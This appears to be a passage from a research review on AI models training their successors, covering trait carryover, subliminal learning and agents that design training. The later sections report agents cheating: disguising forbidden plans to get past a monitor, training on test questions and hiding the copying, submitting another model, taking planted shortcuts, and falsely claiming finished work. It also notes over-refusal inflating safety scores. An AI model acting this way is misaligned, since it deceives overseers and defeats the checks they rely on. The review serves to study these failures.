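| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the text. Both models then went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in midtraining achieved most of the benefit. The researchers had predicted the direction of these effects, which is evidence that the results of training are somewhat predictable.

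After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI was unexpectedly better aligned than the ordinary one. This is possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to remove.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated the midtraining experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in that study. In realistic conversations, the first two copies scored about the same on most tests and at least as well as the third. When the copies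 acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the copy trained on documents about aligned AI. OpenAI's researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that both kinds of document may draw the model's attention to alignment, much as inoculation prompting uses undesirable examples. They left out the usual safety training and tried only one set of documents, so other versions may work better. For now, designers can predict how such documents affect answers about similar situations much better than how they affect an agent's behaviour.

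### Whether foresight keeps up with the systems it has to predict

A more capable designer may be better at predicting the results of training, but its successor may also be harder to predict. No study has measured whether the designer's ability to predict improves faster than the difficulty of prediction increases. Existing experiments give only partial evidence on each.

General ability has not yet made models good at predicting the results of training. The best prompted forecaster in the study by Chen and colleagues was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.653, ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test with equal numbers of cases where the failure did and did not increase, the two newer models were each right about half the time. Experience with past outcomes helped more. Similarly, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*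 (2026) found that small models trained on past results matched or beat leading models at picking the better research idea. But more records may not help for long, since Chen and colleagues' formula stopped improving after about 1,000 cases.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are harder to predict. The insecure-code data affected GPT-4o much more than weaker models, perhaps because a model has to understand why hiding a flaw is wrong before it can infer anything about character from the code. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Evans reported an even stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. Other narrow datasets misalign weaker models too, so the pattern may be specific to code. In a separate project, researchers wanted to practise forecasting surprising results but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They suspected that the models were too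 small.

Other results are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to twelve weaker models and tested it on the five strongest. It scored about 0.80, the same as when they split the models at random, so within this range the stronger models were no harder to predict. Liu and colleagues found that four models from two families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, represent values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84. What a designer learns from one model may therefore apply to the next.

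The project on surprising results also trained models to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning, so a larger forecaster also had a larger model to predict. A model with 4 billion parameters predicted better than simple methods, but one with half a billion did not. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and fine-tuning had barely changed the smaller model's answers, so there was little to predict.

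A designer in a chain would usually face a harder task than these forecasters, because it would have to predict a successor at least as capable as itself. The leading models in the study by Chen and colleagues failed to predict even systems weaker than themselves. New error can halve at every layer, as in the earlier example, only if designers get better at prediction faster than their successors become harder to predict. No experiment has yet shown designers improving that quickly.

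## Experiments in which models are trained on their predecessors' outputs

Researchers can measure what training passes on even if they can't predict it. They give one model a trait, train a second model on the first model's outputs, and check how much of the trait the second model has. Repeating this gives a rough estimate of the carryover factor for errors that spread through training data.

Pope and two colleagues argued in the research agenda *Supervising AIs Improving AIs* that changes to data are riskier than changes to the learning algorithm or the network's architecture. One reason was Pope's view that data shape a model's values more than its architecture does. They also argued that a new architecture is unlikely to stop existing alignment methods from working, and that AI systems were closer to automating work on data than work on algorithms. This last point has become less true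 now that AI agents also write training code.

### Seven traits over repeated training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran such chains for seven traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The traits were a mystical, gushing tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, misalignment in the form of risky financial advice, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

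The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. They had this model answer open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. That copy wrote the answers used to train the next copy, and so on. In a second version, the models wrote free-form documents, like the AI-written text that now enters pretraining data. In both versions, the trait passed from one model to the next only through the text.

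GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

Most traits faded or stayed level. A trait grew in 12 of the 270 trials with documents: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. When models trained on enough answers, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing, which corresponds to a carryover factor of about 1.

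Amplification often depended on tiny differences in the amount of data. Superstitious optimism grew when the seeded model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues also repeated the runs with answers that had shown amplification. With the same seeded model but new random choices, 43 of 170 repeats showed it again, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they retrained the seeded model too, only 1 of 170 did. This last figure overstates how fragile amplification is, because some retrained models never acquired the trait.

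The choice of traits may also have favoured decay. In a chain of Bayesian learners, hypotheses drift towards what the learners already favour. The original models scored below 5 for hopelessness, so a chain that keeps returning to them should tend to lose that trait. An error the original model already leans towards could behave differently. Roe and colleagues mention an experiment in which GPT-2, a much older model, became more politically biased as it trained on its own political articles.

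### Continuing from the last model or starting again

Preference training was the main exception. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always preferred the newest version.

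When each training cycle started from the latest model, bliss and superstitious optimism grew from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme level. Cynicism about human nature grew moderately and misalignment only slightly. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. They did grow in one setting with unusually aggressive training, but stopped growing after the second cycle.

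The standard DPO loss for one pair of answers helps to explain the difference:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right).$$

Here π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of it from the start of the cycle. The preferred answer is *y*<sub>c</sub> and the rejected one is *y*<sub>r</sub>. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the frozen copy.

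At the start of a cycle, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms in the bracket are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, however strong the trait already is. Training then lowers the loss by moving the model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. Suppose this adds 10 points to the trait. If each cycle continues from the latest model, the frozen copy also has the points already gained and training adds another 10, so the trait is up by 20 points after two cycles and 30 after three. If every cycle restarts from the original model, the trait ends up about 10 points above its original level each time.

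In the recursion, continuing corresponds to a carryover of 1, with new error that always points in the same direction. Restarting protects against this by making the original model an anchor, but the developer also loses any useful skills from the earlier cycles.

Imitation doesn't amplify the trait in this way, because its target is the predecessor's own level of the trait. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they let one model keep training on its own documents without restarting. This weakens Pope's argument somewhat, because the predecessor supplied data in every version, but whether the trait grew depended on the learning rule and the starting point.

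### Amplification and loss of coherence

Models with amplified traits often stopped making sense. One chain for superstitious optimism reached nearly the highest possible score with answers that were mostly strings of lucky emojis. When misalignment was amplified in documents, the text became short, repetitive insults.

A likely reason is that each model learns from a small sample of its predecessor's text. Variety disappears, as it does in model collapse, while phrases or symbols found in almost every example become more common. The grader uses these same phrases and symbols to detect the trait, so the score can rise while the answers get worse. Roe and colleagues see this decline in quality as a natural defence, since developers are unlikely to release a model that answers in emojis.

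Incoherent output is an incomplete warning sign of amplified traits. Under continual preference training, the grader still rated most answers as coherent, although sentences became much shorter. Models with amplified sycophancy stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. If developers filtered out incoherent text at each cycle, they might remove the warning sign without removing the trait.

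### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these chains, a reader could see the trait in the training text. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues showed that a trait can also spread through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is sometimes cats. Misalignment can spread in the same way.

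Cloud's team found the effect when teacher and student began as the same model, but not when they began with different random parameters. Their theoretical explanation depends on this shared start. Suppose both models start from the same parameters and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ<sub>T</sub>. Let *J* be the table that gives the effect of each parameter on the output for some input, such as a list of numbers. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters change by Δ<sub>S</sub> = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, and

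$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

Whatever the input is about, the student therefore moves towards the teacher's change if the teacher's output has shifted at all, and never moves away from it. If the two models had started with different parameters, each would have its own table, and this result would not follow. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that both models need the same internal structures linking a bias to small shifts in unrelated outputs.

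Later work suggests that a shared starting point helps but is not essential. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models whose history they could vary. When teacher and student started as identical Pythia models, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had the same starting parameters but saw the pretraining text in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When both the parameters and the order differed, they were 19% and less than 1 point.

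In the Pythia models, the frequency of each number carried much of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the students still acquired 40 to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the original lists. In another family of models, the range was only 5 to 36%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained only a small add-on to the network (a method called LoRA), but not when they trained every parameter. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in about 20% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues, however, did find the effect when they trained every parameter of a 160-million-parameter model. Filtering the text therefore cannot guarantee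 that nothing carries over along a chain of models, particularly if each developer trains successors from the same base model.

### Separating the teacher from the data

When a student model imitates a teacher's answers, it is hard to tell whether a trait the student picks up comes from the teacher or from the subject of the answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated these two sources. They made teachers misaligned on one kind of task, such as giving medical advice, and used them to train students that began as the original, well-behaved model.

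The researchers compared three ways of training a student model from a teacher model. In the first, the student imitated the teacher's answers. In the second, it learned to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word in those answers. In the third, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher rated how likely each word was. Before using the teacher's answers to varied everyday questions, the researchers filtered out any that looked misaligned.

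The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Dividing the student's rise above 6.7% by the teacher's rise gives a rough carryover factor.

| Training method | Misaligned after everyday questions | Carryover | Misaligned after maths problems | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 0.66 | 25.6% | 0.25 |
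| Match the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 0.85 | 31.8% | 0.33 |
| Student writes, teacher rates | 67.2% | 0.79 | 24.5% | 0.23 |

Maths problems transmitted much less misalignment, although the researchers used more than six times as many of them. The data therefore affected how much misalignment the student inherited, while the teacher determined in which tasks it appeared. In one test with another model, Askin and colleagues used a teacher that was misaligned when tutoring on medicine, but took the training answers from a model that was misaligned when summarizing sports news. The student was misaligned 51.7% of the time, almost the same as when the medical model supplied the answers (52.8%). When they swapped the two models' roles, the rate was 12.8%.

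If carryover stayed at 0.66, only about an eighth of the misalignment would remain after five layers. But Askin and colleagues measured a single layer, and their student always started as the well-behaved model, which pulls the result back toward good behavior, much as restarting did in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. An aligned teacher had an even stronger effect, bringing misaligned students back to nearly the original level under all three methods, perhaps because the models had extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

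### Selecting among a model's own answers

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They often keep the answers that the model is most confident in, that it has revised, or that agree with its other answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods of this general kind, which train a model to agree with itself. They applied each method to open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after giving each model one of four faults.

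| Fault | Share of runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Sycophancy usually got worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that look the same from one answer to the next. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The answers of a smaller and a larger model differed about ten times as much on the reward hacking tasks as on the sycophancy tasks.

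They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies a fault if higher scores go with a higher chance of the fault, and reduces it if they go with a lower chance. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always get the highest scores. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of every three answers, the sycophantic share rises to 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, about 66%. If the next model reproduces that share and the developer selects in the same way again, it rises to 96%. Pope's agenda describes a similar loop, in which a slightly prejudiced model deletes texts it rates as implausible, and the next model learns a stronger prejudice from the texts that remain.

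In most of the tests by Africa and Mani, however, the scores barely predicted the fault. They therefore attribute most of the changes to how the methods shift the overall style and content of the training answers. Selection and revision seem to matter more for sycophancy. When they trained models on one unselected answer per question, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, but it rose by 4.2 points when they kept the most confident answer and by 7.8 when they had the model revise its draft. The fall with unselected answers fits what Roe and colleagues found for plain imitation.

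Each experiment covered only one round of consistency training. Sycophancy rose most in Llama base models, by almost 20 points, and barely changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. In a few runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased instead of falling, so the pattern may change with model size.

### A drift index for repeated revision

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a way to detect changes in a system's goals while it improves itself. They had Qwen3-8B answer 189 questions about coding, mathematics and factual accuracy, then revise each answer for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, they calculated a Goal Drift Index:

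$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}}.$$

Each Δ measures how far the new answers have moved from the first ones. For example, Δ<sub>format</sub> compares features such as length and the number of lines. The average index was 0.335, below the warning threshold of 0.44, while code quality scores rose by 18.3%.

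The index measures changes in text, which are a poor guide to goals. Replacing a wrong program with a correct one can change much of the text without changing what the model is trying to do. In the hospital example, changing "may show a fracture" to "shows a fracture" would hardly affect the index, although this is the error that matters. Sahoo and colleagues accept that staying close to the first answer proves little if that answer is already misaligned. In the factual questions, they counted 170 breaches of their rules, more than half of them fabrications, even though the average index stayed below the threshold.

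The experiment also involves no training. Each cycle only gives the same model a new prompt, so the experiment cannot measure what one trained system passes to another. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

### Weak supervisors and stronger students

The idea of a chain in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one is older than these studies. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in 2023 as part of their work on weak-to-strong generalization. They asked whether a strong model could learn a task well from a weaker model's faulty answers, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured the performance gap recovered:

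$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The student falls short of the ceiling by half as much as the supervisor does, so 1 − PGR works like a carryover factor for ability.

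In chess puzzles, students recovered much of the gap when they were only a little stronger than their supervisor, but less when they were far stronger. Burns and colleagues therefore inserted two models of intermediate size, each trained on the answers of the one before. The final model did better than one trained directly by the weakest supervisor. In preliminary tests on language tasks, the chain helped only slightly, and it did not help at all in training models to predict which answers people prefer. In those two settings, a large difference in strength between student and supervisor had not reduced recovery, so there was little for the intermediate models to improve.

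In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues proved a condition under which a student will outperform its supervisor. Let *t* be the correct answers, *w* the supervisor's and *s* the student's. Suppose that the student can represent the correct answers, that any average of two functions it can learn is also one it can learn, and that it fits the supervisor's answers as closely as it can. Then

$$\lVert s-t\rVert^2\ \le\ \lVert w-t\rVert^2-\lVert s-w\rVert^2.$$

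If the supervisor's squared error is 10 and the student's squared disagreement with the supervisor is 4, the student's squared error is at most 6. The student improves on the supervisor because it cannot copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. A second student with the same abilities could copy the first one exactly, so the chain would improve no further. Similarly, if a student can represent its supervisor's wrong goal perfectly, the bound guarantees no improvement, and the student can inherit the whole error.

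Burns and colleagues, like the researchers in the other experiments, chose the models, the tasks and the learning rule at every step. The predecessors only supplied answers or ratings. A predecessor that designed the training could also decide whether its successor restarts from the original model, which answers to keep, and whether to train the successor by imitation or by reward. Those choices strongly affected how far traits spread in these experiments.

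## Experiments in which AI agents design the training of other models

In several experiments from 2026, people told AI agents which score to raise, and the agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which results to build on. The agents often raised the score a great deal. Whether the trained models also improved in ways the score did not measure depended on how people had built the score and what they had forbidden the agents to do.

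### Agents that search for alignment methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated alignment researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The agents tried to reduce ten known faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power-seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), and giving in to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document the model is reading).

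Four agents first surveyed the published research on a fault. Five others then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before it had any results of its own. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

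The rules banned test data and any training answers written by the agent or by a larger model. Most methods therefore used the small model's own answers. This largely prevented traits from spreading the way they did when each model learned from its predecessor's text. A flaw in the agent could still affect which method it chose.

People had selected three to five benchmarks for each fault, meaning standard tests with a scoring rule. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new model closed, then combined the results for all *k* benchmarks:

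$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad S=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{k}c_b\Big)^{1/k}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives *c* = 0.5. The combined score *S* is a geometric mean, so uneven progress lowers it. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but *S* is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, *S* is zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

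### Results on tests the agents did not see

For all ten faults, the model trained with the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations meant to bring out a fault and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

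Some faults were much harder to reduce than others. The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on the scored benchmarks, while the best for sycophancy closed about 26%. The methods for all ten faults also lowered accuracy in following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the capability check because it had so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

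For two faults, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The audit runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audit came in the lower half of the ranking. Above the middle, agents kept raising the benchmark score, but the audit results improved little or not at all. The benchmarks may have stopped tracking the wider behaviour at that point, the small models may have been near their limit, or the gains may have continued too slowly for so few audits to detect. The deception method near the bottom shows another risk, because it raised the benchmark score slightly but made the model do worse in the audit.

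### One benchmark or several

The good results depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents optimized for only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

The researchers repeated this test with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents that each optimized a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap in one team, 24% in another and 79% in the third. They then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not seen. For every team, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

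Part of the explanation is that a jailbreak benchmark contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, however many requests there are. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for methods that passed a check on such refusals. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

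The failure on other attacks is closer to the red doors in the maze. If the test had included a second style of attack, a model that resists only the first would have lost points. By the rule used earlier, this is a learning gap, but whoever chose the benchmark could have prevented it by including more styles. Using several benchmarks from different sources did this. Chen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict how well a given benchmark will generalize, so they recommend optimizing for as many benchmarks as possible.

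A broad measure can still have a design gap. The researchers also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used the audit to score ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. The researchers, not the agents, predicted that refusing more requests would be the easiest way for a model to look safe, so they rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before training. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted result scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0 and looked safer on nine of the ten behaviours. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the check, the search would have selected a less helpful model.

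### Comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could test a method, see the score and try again, while each person submitted an idea without trying it. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If random error moved each score by about 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a reason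 for people to choose the benchmarks, agents to search for methods, and people to refine the results, rather than as a direct comparison.

In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

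A model that learns to ignore a false statement in a prompt might learn to ignore everything added to a prompt, including legitimate instructions. To prevent this, the agent wrote pairs of prompts for its version that differed only in whether the added statement was true, so the model had to base its response on that difference. It also included examples in which the right response was to obey an added instruction. The agent described the problem before training, which looks like foresight, but it had access to earlier results from its team and may have learned about the problem by trial and error.

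### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In these tests, a leading model trained much smaller ones. Chen and colleagues also ran an early test in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training of a stronger successor, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours and tried more than 50 sets of training data. It made the winning set of about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on that set scored 65% for alignment on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

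People kept control of most of the method:

- They chose the starting model, which had already had some training on alignment-related data.
- They fixed the training algorithm, so Sonnet 5 could change only the data.
- They chose the ten faults and the audit that measured them.
- They rejected any result that made one of the faults significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it better at noticing tests.

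The seven-point difference probably understates how far the model was from the released one. Sonnet 5's result is the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit it was optimizing, and that audit covers only ten of the many faults Anthropic's training has to deal with. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behaviour again.

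Keeping the algorithm fixed may have limited what Sonnet 5 could achieve. In another experiment, agents working on sycophancy in a small model closed 4.5% of the gap when they could use any data but only ordinary imitation as the learning rule. They closed 18.7% when they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions. Each condition had only one run, but the result counts against assuming that control over data matters more than control over the learning rule. It also suggests that a designer free to change both could do more good or more harm.

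The test shows that a slightly weaker model can improve a stronger one when people provide a good measure. It doesn't give a carryover factor, because the audit measures how the new model behaves but not how much of that behaviour comes from Sonnet 5's faults.

### Cheating by the designers

An AI designer can also raise its score by breaking the rules. A monitoring model read everything the agents wrote in the main experiments, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In 10, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. Some cases belong to more than one type. Only one cheating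 attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it repeated a method that already worked and scored well by luck.

Agents with more freedom cheated in cruder ways. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), each agent had ten hours on one processor to raise a base model's score on a single benchmark. The agents were allowed to use any training method and the internet, but not to train on the test data or submit a different model. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions.

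In an audit of newly tested agents, a language-model judge flagged 23 cases of suspected cheating by five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them directly. MiniMax M2.5 repeated a set of 448 science questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. After several failed training runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own.

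Agents may also lose track of a rule during a long task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI service. About four and a half hours later, after several failures, it did so. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

When each AI system in a chain designs the next one's training, a fixed test can give people a constant standard for detecting errors. This kind of cheating makes the test less useful for detecting other errors, because once a designer trains a model on the test questions, a high score shows mainly that the model remembers them.

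*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut in the data. The agents trained simple prediction models, not language models, on tables of numbers. In one task, each row comes from a source, such as a device, that has its own hidden offset. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can score very well on the public test by looking up each source's offset instead of learning a general rule. This shortcut fails on a hidden test with new sources.

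Averaged over two language-model judges, 57.1% of runs ended with a solution that relied on a shortcut. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against such shortcuts, but the warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 points.

| Agent | Shortcut taken, no warning | Shortcut taken, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
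| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi K2.5 looks better than it was, because it ran no recorded experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, its rate was 46.8%. Ignorance does not explain most of the cases, since six of the seven agents had usually named the problem or questioned the method in their own notes when both judges agreed that they had taken a shortcut. Without the warning, though, some agents may have taken the instruction to raise the public score at face value.

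The rates of 2.4% and 57.1% measure different things. Every BaitBench task contained a planted shortcut, and the judges counted any final solution that used it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor blocked forbidden code before it ran, so the lower rate may be due more to these precautions than to better behavior by the agents. The researchers also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

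### Whether more capable agents cheat less

These experiments don't show that cheating declines as agents become more capable. In PostTrainBench, the best agent was also flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking. But the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags. In BaitBench, Claude Opus 4.6 took shortcuts somewhat more often than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took them slightly less often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Both differences are within the margin of error.

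How often an agent cheats may depend as much on the difficulty of the task as on the agent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite developers' tests with coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. A more capable designer may cheat less on a given task but still cheat as often overall, because people will give it harder tasks.

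A designer can also exploit a flawed score without having a concept of cheating. The search behind DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, could have favoured a learning rule that exploited a flaw in the games' scoring. The search cannot hide what it did, though, and it has no goals of its own to pass on, so its inherited error is zero. A language model brings its own tendencies to the design, but unlike the search, it can infer what people intended the score to measure and may design for that.

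### Errors where no reliable measure exists

People found all of these faults because they had a second measure, such as a hidden test or a count of refusals. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens without one. They argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

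The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a future system that people cannot safely test in the situations that matter. If people train agents on their own flawed judgements, the agents will make mistakes on these tasks too. Training also rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Later experiments often expose such mistakes in other sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after they have deployed a misaligned system.

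Agents may also make some mistakes that people don't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check for this.

Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose people initially think a new system is equally likely to be safe or scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The system then passes ten safety studies. A safe system would always pass each study, and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, the probability that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and any system would pass them, the probability is about 9%, and even a hundred such studies would hardly reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more assumptions than human researchers do, because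 many agents have the same parameters and training data.

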